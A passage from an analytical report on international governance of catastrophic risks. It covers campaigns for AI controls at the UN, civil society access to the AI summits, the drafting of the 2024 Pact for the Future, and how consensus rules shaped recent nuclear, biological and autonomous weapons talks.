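Leaving the limits open made signatures easier to collect but postponed the hardest disagreements. The deadline will probably pass without such an agreement. In late November 2026, António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a framework within another year. But some governments have moved towards the campaigners' position. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

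Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and researches policy on extreme risks from technology. The institute published his statement on 24 September, the day after the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI. He welcomed leaders' calls for coordination but wanted every country to adopt four measures:

- licences that require companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable, both before they develop it and before they release it;
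- legal liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives, when their systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors;
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

If Yoshua Bengio is right that companies have no convincing technical solution to loss of control, none of them could honestly give the guarantee that the first demand requires for their most advanced systems. Licensing would then amount to a halt. Supporters may consider that the right result, but governments that want the economic benefits of AI are unlikely to agree.

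The fourth demand would give countries without advanced AI companies leverage that supporters of the nuclear ban lack. Austria has little to withhold from a nuclear-armed state, but a large market such as the European Union could refuse to admit an unsafe AI product. A small country acting alone would have much less influence and lose the use of the product. Restricting market access also does little to control models that a company keeps for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would probably begin. The states that host the companies would have to control those models.

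### Companies and public-interest groups

The UN's formal rules do not favour AI companies, which cannot obtain consultative status, although trade associations can. Companies have an advantage mainly where the organisers choose whom to invite. At the Security Council's September 2026 meeting, three of the four outside speakers ran AI companies, the fourth was a scientist, and no campaign group spoke. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was much more open, but it produced no negotiated text.

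The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park have no standing rules on access. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, examined the four held so far. Few civil society groups took part at Bletchley in 2023. The 2025 Paris summit included them in its steering committee and working groups but restricted access to the main event. The Indian government went further in New Delhi in February 2026, admitting the public, setting up working groups and putting civil society sessions on the official programme.

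Even so, Hickok and colleagues found little connection between these sessions and the decisions governments made. On the day of the prime minister's speech, the organisers barred civil society groups while senior executives attended alongside heads of state. The article describes a "participation paradox", in which more groups get to speak but few help to set the agenda. Its evidence is mainly about who could enter which room, and it does not trace particular proposals through to the final declaration, so it cannot show how much civil society groups or companies influenced the text. Two of its writers work for the Global Network Initiative, which has technology companies among its members, so its criticism does not come simply from hostility to business.

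Companies have a good claim to attend, because they know more than anyone else about their unreleased models and governments that want promises from them at a summit have to invite them. But companies stand to lose money from strict rules, and governments that hear mostly from them may underestimate what regulation could achieve. Hickok and colleagues want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together instead of in separate tracks. They also point out that the summits have no permanent secretariat and no open process for choosing hosts, which makes it hard for groups with little money to plan ahead.

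Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates has said it will host the 2028 summit. Each host can set its own terms of access. CIVICUS classes the Emirates among the countries where civil society has the least freedom to operate.

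## How a summit text is drafted: the Pact for the Future

Researchers and campaigners can suggest wording for a summit text, but diplomats decide what it says. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024, is a useful case because the diplomats in charge published successive drafts. Comparing them shows which promises about nuclear war, biological risk and AI became weaker during the talks, though it seldom shows which governments were responsible.

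### From a report to a mandate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the summit in *Our Common Agenda*, a report he published in September 2021. He called for an effort to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", but argued that governments should prepare without waiting for agreed definitions. His proposals included a regular UN report on major risks and an Emergency Platform for coordinating the response to a global crisis.

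In 2023 Guterres followed the report with eleven policy briefs, which turned its general ideas into proposals that diplomats could negotiate. One of them, *A New Agenda for Peace*, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

By then the General Assembly had set the rules for the summit in resolution 76/307 of 8 September 2022. The resolution called for a "concise, action-oriented" document that governments would agree on by consensus before the summit, according to *Summit of the Future* (2024), a record of the process by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The document would cover five subjects: sustainable development and its financing; peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; youth and future generations; and global governance.

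These subjects became the Pact's chapters. No chapter covered catastrophic risk as a whole, so the drafters put climate change under development, nuclear and biological weapons under peace and security, and global emergencies under governance. The Pact does not compare these risks or set priorities among them.

### The drafts

The Assembly's president usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to chair a negotiation and write the drafts. For the Pact, they were Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia. Other pairs of countries led the talks on its two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. Co-facilitators cannot impose their wording, but they have some influence because governments must respond to it.

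Leendertse and Gertze held consultations in December 2023 and invited written proposals from campaign groups, companies and others, according to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Zero Draft*. They released this draft, which had 148 paragraphs, on 26 January 2024. Delegations went through it in two readings, the second of which ended on 3 April, according to the co-facilitators' letter to delegations, *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024). The co-facilitators used a compilation of the results to write the first revision, Rev.1, which came out on 14 May. Three more revisions followed on 17 July, 27 August and 13 September.

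The instruction to be concise had little effect, because every government wants its own priorities included and few will use up goodwill trying to remove another's harmless paragraph. Rev.1 contained 52 actions, Rev.2 had 58 and Rev.3 had 60, before the number fell to 56 in the final text.

### The silence procedure

With less than a month left, the co-facilitators tried to settle the text through a silence procedure, in which a circulated draft stands unless a state objects by a deadline. In their letter of 27 August, they gave delegations until 1 p.m. on 3 September to object to Rev.3.

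The procedure makes agreement the default. A government that mildly dislikes a paragraph can let it pass without endorsing it, while one that objects risks being blamed for holding up everyone else. But a single objection "breaks silence", and once the text is reopened, other states can ask for changes too.

Somebody evidently objected to Rev.3, because Rev.4 appeared ten days after the deadline. States usually send their objections to the co-facilitators, who need not publish them, so outsiders cannot easily establish who broke the silence or why. IISD reports that the last rounds took place behind closed doors. The Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, released the final drafts only on the eve of the summit.

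### What the revisions changed

The table follows three provisions through the drafts. Each became weaker, though at different stages.

| Draft (2024) | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Military uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, January | The weapons "pose an existential threat to humanity" | Conclude a binding treaty "without delay" | Develop "norms, rules and principles" |
| Rev.1, May | The same | Conclude a binding treaty "by 2026" | Establish "robust mechanisms", such as norms and rules |
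| Rev.2, July | A nuclear war "could pose an existential threat" | "Advance with urgency discussions" to develop an instrument | "Identify and address the risks" |
| Rev.4, September | A nuclear war "would visit devastation upon all humankind" | The same, but "without prejudging its nature" | "Identify and address" existing and potential risks |
| Adopted text, 22 September | As in Rev.4 | As in Rev.4 | "Continue to assess" existing and potential risks |

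The wording on nuclear weapons changed in two steps. Rev.2 described the threat as the use of nuclear weapons in a war, rather than the weapons themselves. This matters to states that rely on deterrence. They can argue that their weapons prevent such a war, but they would find it hard to defend keeping weapons they have called a threat to humanity's existence. By Rev.4, the nuclear section no longer used the word "existential".

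Several specific requests to the nuclear-armed states also disappeared. The zero draft included requests that they prevent any use of the weapons "through mistake or miscalculation", reduce the weapons' role in their security strategies and discuss further cuts. Rev.2 still included a request that they not threaten states without nuclear weapons. The adopted text contains no request specifically to the nuclear-armed states.

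Russia is the best-documented opponent. It objected to the language on nuclear weapons throughout the talks, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN*. *Russia Failed to Amend the UN's Pact for the Future*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, says Russia reportedly opposed 25 provisions, including some on disarmament. But the other nuclear powers also rely on deterrence and may have been content to let Russia take the blame.

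Negotiators could not agree on new language, so they took the replacement wording from texts that the nuclear powers had already accepted. The phrase about devastation comes almost word for word from the preamble of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pact also repeats the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which the five recognised nuclear powers used in a joint statement in January 2022.

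The clause on autonomous weapons changed in a similar way. The zero draft used Guterres's proposal but left out his deadline, which Rev.1 restored. Two months later, Rev.2 replaced the promise of a treaty with a promise of discussions. Rev.4 then placed these discussions in the UN's expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, and used the phrase "without prejudging its nature" from that group's mandate. A state that opposed a treaty could therefore accept the Pact and still block one in Geneva. Russia and the United States had resisted a binding treaty there, so they are likely sources of the change, but the drafts alone cannot prove it.

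The clause on military AI became weaker still in the last nine days. Until 13 September, governments were going to "address" the risks, which implies taking action, but in the end they agreed only to keep assessing them. Campaigners had almost no chance to object because the final text came out the day before the summit opened.

They had more success when they had time. The zero draft called for a transition away from fossil fuels, but Rev.1's section on climate change did not mention them. Nearly 80 Nobel prizewinners and world leaders protested at the deletion, and Rev.3 restored the call, according to Climate Home News' *Fossil fuel transition back in draft pact for UN Summit*. The protest probably helped, but governments had also accepted almost the same words at the Dubai climate conference the previous December, so leaving them out would have looked like a retreat.

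A related provision, which in the zero draft urged the Security Council to consider the effects of climate change when it sets the tasks of peace operations, fared worse. Rev.4 only asked governments to take such effects into account "as appropriate", and the adopted Pact has no separate action on the subject. At the summit, Comfort Ero, the head of the International Crisis Group, criticised the weak language on how climate change leads to conflict. Russia vetoed a Council resolution on climate and security in 2021, so it may have opposed this provision too.

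The section on biological weapons became stronger during drafting. The zero draft only recognised the need to prepare for biological risks. Rev.2 added a promise to develop measures against biological weapons, "including possible legally-binding measures", and the promise stayed in the final text. It committed members of the Biological Weapons Convention to nothing new, because they had already given a working group much the same task in December 2022.

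### The vote of 22 September 2024

The talks effectively continued into the summit's opening session. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Vershinin, asked Yang to postpone the decision until governments had agreed on the text. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, he said Russia would otherwise propose an amendment with Belarus and Nicaragua. The amendment stated that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

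Article 2 of the UN Charter already contains that principle, so the amendment would have changed little by itself. The greater danger for the Pact's supporters was that reopening one paragraph would prompt other governments to seek their own changes, with the leaders already in the hall.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The procedural motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against it. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. Russia did not force a vote, but said it was distancing itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact.

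The 143 votes were therefore votes to set the amendment aside, and we don't know how many states would have voted for the Pact itself. Russia had presented the Pact as serving Western interests, which was harder to argue after the African Group made the motion to protect it.

Russia failed because the summit followed the Assembly's rules. Under Resolution 76/307, governments were to reach consensus beforehand, but the Assembly could still vote on the day. Even so, the negotiators had spent months trying to satisfy every government, and the Pact kept the concessions they had made.

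### What governments adopted

The final texts appear together in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). The Pact's 56 actions range from ending hunger and reforming the Security Council to promoting culture and sport. On catastrophic risks, governments agreed on the following:

- The introduction warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The zero draft had called such risks only potential, so this general warning became slightly stronger while the specific one about nuclear weapons disappeared.
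- On nuclear war, governments promise to "take all possible steps" to prevent it, and recommit to eliminating the weapons, without a date.
- On biological risks, they promise better ways to anticipate and prevent outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, in addition to the measures against biological weapons.
- On AI, the Pact itself deals with military uses, while the Compact covers civilian ones.
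- On global emergencies, the Emergency Platform did not survive; Rev.4 had already replaced it with a request to "consider approaches".

The Global Digital Compact has five objectives. Four concern access to digital technology, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and the handling of data. The fifth is to improve the international governance of AI, which led to the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres called the Compact the first "truly universal agreement" on governing AI. "Universal" fairly describes who took part, but the Compact is only a political commitment.

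The Declaration on Future Generations went through three revisions and a silence procedure of its own, as the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* page shows. It asks governments to consider how their decisions will affect people not yet born. In Rev.1, the Pact's summary of this idea referred to the "rights and interests" of future generations. Rev.2 changed "rights" to "needs" and added that governments should balance these against the needs of people alive today. The word "rights" would have suggested that somebody could make a claim on behalf of future people, while governments can decide for themselves how to weigh needs.

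Governments also delayed the first review by two years but made it more prominent. Under the zero draft, it would have taken place by the end of the Assembly's eightieth session, in September 2026. The adopted text puts it at the start of the eighty-third session, in September 2028, with presidents and prime ministers attending.

### Carrying out the Pact

Germany and Namibia stayed involved after the summit, and on 27 February 2026 they and Guterres's office held a briefing on the Pact's progress, as IISD (2026) reports. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called implementation a "test of credibility" and noted that member states must carry out most of the commitments. Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, described a new public dashboard for tracking progress. The dashboard monitors actions led by the UN, which are the smaller share of the commitments. Several governments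 asked for better indicators and for early work on the 2028 review.

Baerbock then held a stocktake on 14 July 2026. According to IISD's account of the meeting (2026), the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, said the results so far included at least $700 billion in extra lending capacity at the multilateral development banks, a new platform for borrowing countries, and a proposal for measuring progress by more than economic output. None of the results IISD attributes to her concerned nuclear weapons, pandemics or other catastrophic risks. During the discussion, some countries called for binding safeguards on AI.

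Even the financial results are hard to credit to the Pact. The development banks' shareholders decide how much the banks can lend, and the banks had begun to expand lending before the summit, partly in response to a G20 review that the Pact's drafts cite. The proposal on measuring progress is a clearer success. In the Pact, governments asked Guterres to appoint a group of experts and set a deadline for their report. The experts reported within a year, and governments have started to negotiate over the result.

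The UN is also short of money. In March 2025, while member states were late with their payments, Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative, a programme of savings and reforms. The Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion for 2025. Mohammed called UN80 the "operational vehicle" for delivering the Pact, and many participants in the July meeting described the two as complementary.

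That is an optimistic view, since an organisation with fewer staff usually finds it harder to take on new work. The cuts mainly threaten the tasks that the Pact gave UN officials, such as writing reports, advising governments and monitoring progress. They cannot explain the lack of visible progress on nuclear risk, because a state needs no money from the UN to reduce its reliance on nuclear weapons.

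Participants in July saw the 2028 review and the talks on what should follow the UN's development goals after 2030 as the chance to turn the 56 actions into measurable results. Combining the two could draw more leaders to the review, but it could also leave little time for catastrophic risks, because the development goals already dominated the stocktake.

### Whether so broad a text can matter

Critics say the Pact promises too much to too many people. Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, compared Rev.1 with Rev.2 in *Unpacking the Pact for the Future* (2024) and called the result "weakened, diluted". Its analysis dealt with funding, development and human rights, so dissatisfaction with the revisions extended beyond the clauses on weapons.

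The Pact's breadth is itself a problem for reducing catastrophic risks. Only about one action in ten deals directly with these risks, and the Pact names poverty as the greatest global challenge. A government could carry out most of the actions and truthfully report good progress without doing anything to make a catastrophe less likely.

A broad text is useful because it lets governments trade support on one issue for gains on another. A country with heavy debts and no AI industry may care little about AI governance, but it has a reason to accept a text that also promises reform of international lending. A summit devoted only to catastrophic risks would have had less to offer such a country, and might have produced a sharper text with fewer supporters.

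Defenders of texts like the Pact also argue that agreed language gives later negotiators somewhere to start, and the drafting of the Pact supports them. Besides the wording from 1968 and 2022, the nuclear section reuses a sentence from the final document of the Assembly's first special session on disarmament, in 1978. Diplomats still relied on that sentence 46 years later because no government could easily object to something it had long accepted.

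But previously agreed language can also limit what negotiators achieve, and they can weaken it further. The 1978 sentence referred to measures to "halt and reverse the arms race", whereas the Pact refers to measures to avoid one, which implies that it has not begun. And because "existential threat" appeared in three drafts before being dropped, a nuclear-armed state can now tell anyone who proposes the phrase again that governments have already considered and rejected it.

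The best evidence that the Pact matters is the AI panel, which the Assembly created within a year of adopting the Compact. Checking whether a clause gives a particular body a task it can complete is a better comparison than counting actions. The clauses that led to the panel and to the expert group on economic measures set such tasks, and both produced results. The nuclear section contains promises by governments in general, with no task, deadline or body to report on them.

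Governments that wanted more on nuclear war had to pursue it outside the Pact. Three months after the summit, the Assembly ordered its new study of the effects of nuclear war through a separate resolution. The resolution did not need consensus, so its sponsors did not have to change it to win over the nuclear-armed states that opposed it.

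## Deciding by consensus: nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons

Russia could not block the Pact for the Future because the General Assembly could vote. The main meetings on nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others would accept.

### How one state can block a text

If 130 delegations each have a 99 per cent chance of accepting a draft and decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is only about 27 per cent. Real delegations agree more often than this because they consult one another and the chair keeps revising the text to satisfy whoever is unhappy. But the revisions favour the states most willing to end the talks without an agreement, so the result tends to be whatever those states will tolerate.

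Negotiators put square brackets around wording they have not agreed on. In the current talks on biological weapons, delegates highlight text in yellow once they have accepted it informally and in green once they have accepted it in a formal session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for a network of NGOs. Even the green text is provisional, because no state has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole document fails. A state can therefore hold up one paragraph to win a concession on another.

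A government that blocks a text risks taking the blame, but if it objects in private consultations, the other states traditionally do not name it in the formal session. States that share the objection can also keep quiet and let one of them take the criticism.

The chair has some discretion in declaring consensus. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the Mexican president of the talks declared consensus over Bolivia's open objection. A chair is much less likely to try this against a nuclear-armed state whose cooperation the agreement needs.

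The consensus rule survives because powerful states are reluctant to join talks where others could outvote them on their own weapons. In February 2026, delegates discussing biological weapons were still divided over the rule. Some considered it the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while others worried that it gives every state a veto (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026).

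### The Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, known as safeguards, of their nuclear facilities. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and every member may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

The 1995 review conference also had to decide whether to extend the treaty, which had been in force for 25 years. The treaty allowed a majority of its members to make that decision. Supporters of a permanent extension already had enough co-sponsors to win a vote, so their opponents had little to gain from blocking consensus. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, states without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and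 a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. None of the later conferences could fall back on a majority vote in the same way.

In 2000, members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. Several steps soon failed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although one step had been to preserve it, and negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons never began. The 2005 conference ended without a substantive agreement, partly because the United States would not reaffirm what it had accepted five years earlier.

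The 2010 conference produced a 64-point action plan. Members also expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons, and campaigners for a ban then cited this statement repeatedly. Members planned a conference on the Middle East zone for 2012, but it never took place.

That unkept promise led to the next failure, in 2015, when the United States blocked the final document over a new proposal for a conference on the zone. In 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) recounts both failures and describes the third in detail.

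Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. On the first day, the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. By the end, the main obstacle was paragraph 15 of an eight-page draft, which stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

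The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that consensus was impossible. He never formally put the draft to the conference, and said that for this reason no state had blocked it. His decision protected his neutrality, but it also meant that no government had to reject the text in public.

### Whether a missing document harms the treaty

Viet had warned that the treaty could lose its credibility after another failure, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime". Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) is nearly as pessimistic. It calls the review process the best way to deal with problems such as nuclear build-ups, but also describes it as "becoming irrelevant".

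A less alarming interpretation is that the conferences keep failing for a reason members could correct. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. He argues that reviews should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

Without the paragraph on Iran, the 2026 draft might still have failed over another disagreement. Viet called that paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse but said that other sections had caused difficulties too. Six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects. Viet did not put the text forward, so the number of states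 that would have objected is unknown.

The treaty's obligations remain in force whether or not a conference agrees on a final document, and the treaty survived earlier failures to agree in 1980, 1990 and 2005. By the 2026 conference, North Korea was the only member that had announced its withdrawal. An agreed document does not guarantee progress either, as the years after the 2000 and 2010 conferences showed. The largest cuts in nuclear weapons since the 1980s came from decisions in Washington and Moscow and from their bilateral treaties.

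The harm is more likely to be gradual. If the next conference takes place in 2031 and succeeds, members will have gone 21 years without an agreed final document. States without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage over the treaty's duration in 1995, partly in exchange for better reviews. If those reviews produce nothing, these states have less reason to accept new duties, such as more intrusive inspections. Still, the lack of a final document in 2026 probably did less damage than the events behind it. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, had found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, and two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities under those safeguards. A final document could not have fixed either problem.

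### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system for checking that members comply. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining. In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Other members could have continued without the United States, but they saw little point, and the talks stopped.

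The first American argument is serious, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and a weapons laboratory can be small. But inspections can be useful without catching every violator, since even a moderate chance of discovery makes a secret programme riskier.

Members did not seriously take up verification again until their 2022 review conference, which created a working group to study it along with six other subjects. They also proposed two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to help countries cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology, as Article X of the convention requires.

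Agreement on both bodies seemed close in December 2024. The working group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wanted it to recommend a special conference to set them up in 2025. On the evening before the session's last day, Russia took a position that abruptly ended the consultations, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024). The dispute was about how to read the 2022 mandate. Meyer complained the next morning that the group was now being told to finish every subject on its agenda before either body could start work, and that the delay would leave them "born old". Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, disagreed with Russia's interpretation.

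CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) reports that almost 40 delegations spoke in the closing session and many expressed regret. Belgium asked which state had objected, for those who had not been in the room. The meeting ended without an answer, and Russia later claimed that it had raised its nameplate to speak before the chair closed the session. In its yearbook, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, still wrote only that "one State party" had objected. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said it shared most delegations' strong interest in cooperation and assistance, which one of the bodies it had just delayed was meant to promote. A state can therefore block a proposal on procedural grounds even when it supports the proposal in principle.

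The group also missed its next target, failing to adopt a final report in December 2025. Since then it has moved faster. CBW Events reported at the time that delegates had accepted 75 per cent of the draft, at least provisionally, by the end of the February 2026 session. The share had reached 93.5 per cent by the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

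These percentages measure the amount of text, not its difficulty. One remaining dispute is over export controls. Some members want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales that could contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this question as still deeply contested. In August the chair also set aside the questions of what role consensus should have in the new bodies and what powers the members' annual meeting should have.

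Iran and Russia have raised the most prominent objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention. The United States has objected too, questioning references to legally binding verification and holding out alone against a compromise on how to select scientific experts.

Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The next two review conferences are in 2027 and 2032, so a measure that misses the first could wait another five years. Guthrie notes that negotiators often make their final compromises only when time is very short, though talks have also failed because negotiators left too much for the last few days.

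### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Large numbers of them could make a war between nuclear powers escalate faster than leaders can control, though a single one is not a global catastrophic risk. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols.

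For the last three years, a group of government experts had worked under a cautious mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding (UNODA, 2025). The experts agreed on a set of elements in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening of that conference on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, suggests that they had a large majority, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) says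 that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports from Geneva on how the main proposal lost its force over about two days.

| Time | Proposed task for the next two years |
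|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "negotiate" and "protocol" in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
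| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This position was effective whether or not the claim was true, because other delegates cannot persuade someone who lacks the authority to concede. The majority could only keep weakening its own proposal or leave without an agreement.

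The experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, considered this a significant step forward. He told AFP that the work should clarify which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks states serious about one must now pursue it elsewhere.

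The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. The experts must now write an instrument instead of a list of its possible elements, and they have a deadline. But the United States and Russia conceded nothing on whether the instrument will be legally binding, and either can still block a binding protocol when the drafting ends.

### What the alternatives would lose

The simplest alternative to consensus is to vote. The rules for reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allow a two-thirds majority to decide substantive matters if efforts at consensus fail. The rules for meetings on biological weapons also permit voting, but in practice members of both treaties avoid it. Guthrie explains that most states hesitate because they could be in the minority next time, and that a vote would be unprecedented under the biological weapons convention.

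Whether a vote would help depends on what the majority wants to do. In December 2024 a majority could have recommended the special conference, and a majority at that conference could have created the scientific body. Its experts could have begun work without Russia's approval, although Russia might have refused to cooperate or send experts. A vote on disarmament would achieve much less, because only the nuclear powers can reduce their arsenals. Outvoting Russia over Zaporizhzhia in 2022 would have produced a final document that Russia rejected, and might have encouraged it to stop attending. The 1995 extension suggests that voting can be most useful as a threat, since states have less reason to hold out when the others can proceed without them.

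Supporters can also take a blocked text to another forum. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia and its allies took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty strengthened the norm against testing, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and India, one of the 44, has not signed it. The General Assembly also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it. That treaty entered into force the following year, and China later joined, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it.

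The United States and Russia would probably not join an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated in the General Assembly, at least at first, just as no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty. The treaty would still bind its members and might make such weapons harder to defend politically. Staying in the present forum would keep the leading military powers in the talks, but they have taken part for thirteen years without yet agreeing to any binding limits.

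For biological weapons, some delegates have privately discussed using the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It bans the use of biological weapons, so its members could work on investigating alleged attacks and on the scientific advice investigators need. But it does not ban possessing the weapons, and it does not promise peaceful cooperation as the convention does, so many developing countries would lose the part of the negotiations that offers them the most.

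Goodman's diagnosis suggests a third option, separating regional disputes from the main text. A review conference could adopt a general document and address a particular conflict in a separate resolution or a statement by the president. Members did something similar in 1995, when they adopted a resolution on the Middle East alongside the decision to extend the treaty. Since 2019, a separate UN conference has met regularly to discuss the Middle East zone. Israel and the United States have stayed away, but the conference gave Arab states another place to pursue the issue, and other issues blocked the 2022 and 2026 reviews.

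This separation would disadvantage states at the centre of a dispute, because holding up the main text is often their best chance of being heard. Egypt and other Arab states accepted the permanent extension of the treaty in 1995 partly because of the Middle East resolution, and might not have done so if the conference had refused to discuss the region. Iran's dispute with the United States would be even harder to set aside, because it concerns a member's compliance with safeguards and military attacks on inspected facilities. A general document that left out both would contain little about whether the treaty's inspection system is working.

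## Voluntary commitments: the AI summits

Since 2023, governments have held international AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits have no treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff, and commitments made there are not legally binding. A government that dislikes a text can refuse to sign it but, unlike in talks that require consensus, cannot block it. The commitments that matter most for catastrophic risk came from companies, which agreed in Seoul to publish plans for managing the most serious risks from their models.

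### How the series works

The host government chooses the agenda and the guests, and leads the drafting. Other governments can settle their positions before their leaders arrive. On 5 February 2025, for example, EU member states opened a written procedure to approve the Paris text. They extended it twice and finished the next evening, four days before the summit began, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). All of them voted to endorse the text as a non-binding instrument.

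The host can also ask companies, which cannot join treaties, to sign voluntary commitments of their own. Signing may earn them goodwill from governments that could regulate them, and a company that refuses will stand out from competitors that signed.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a paper by an Oxford-led group, argued that the first two summits produced results because no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable AI systems, frequent meetings kept up the pressure, and the involvement of heads of government strengthened the safety teams inside companies. Each summit also gave participants a deadline for what they had promised at the previous one. The group was not independent of the summits or the industry, since organisers of earlier summits took part in its workshop and one of the main co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

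The weakness of this arrangement is that a new host has no duty to continue the last one's work. The four hosts have had quite different priorities.

| Summit | Host's emphasis | Governments and organisations that signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None of the countries represented |
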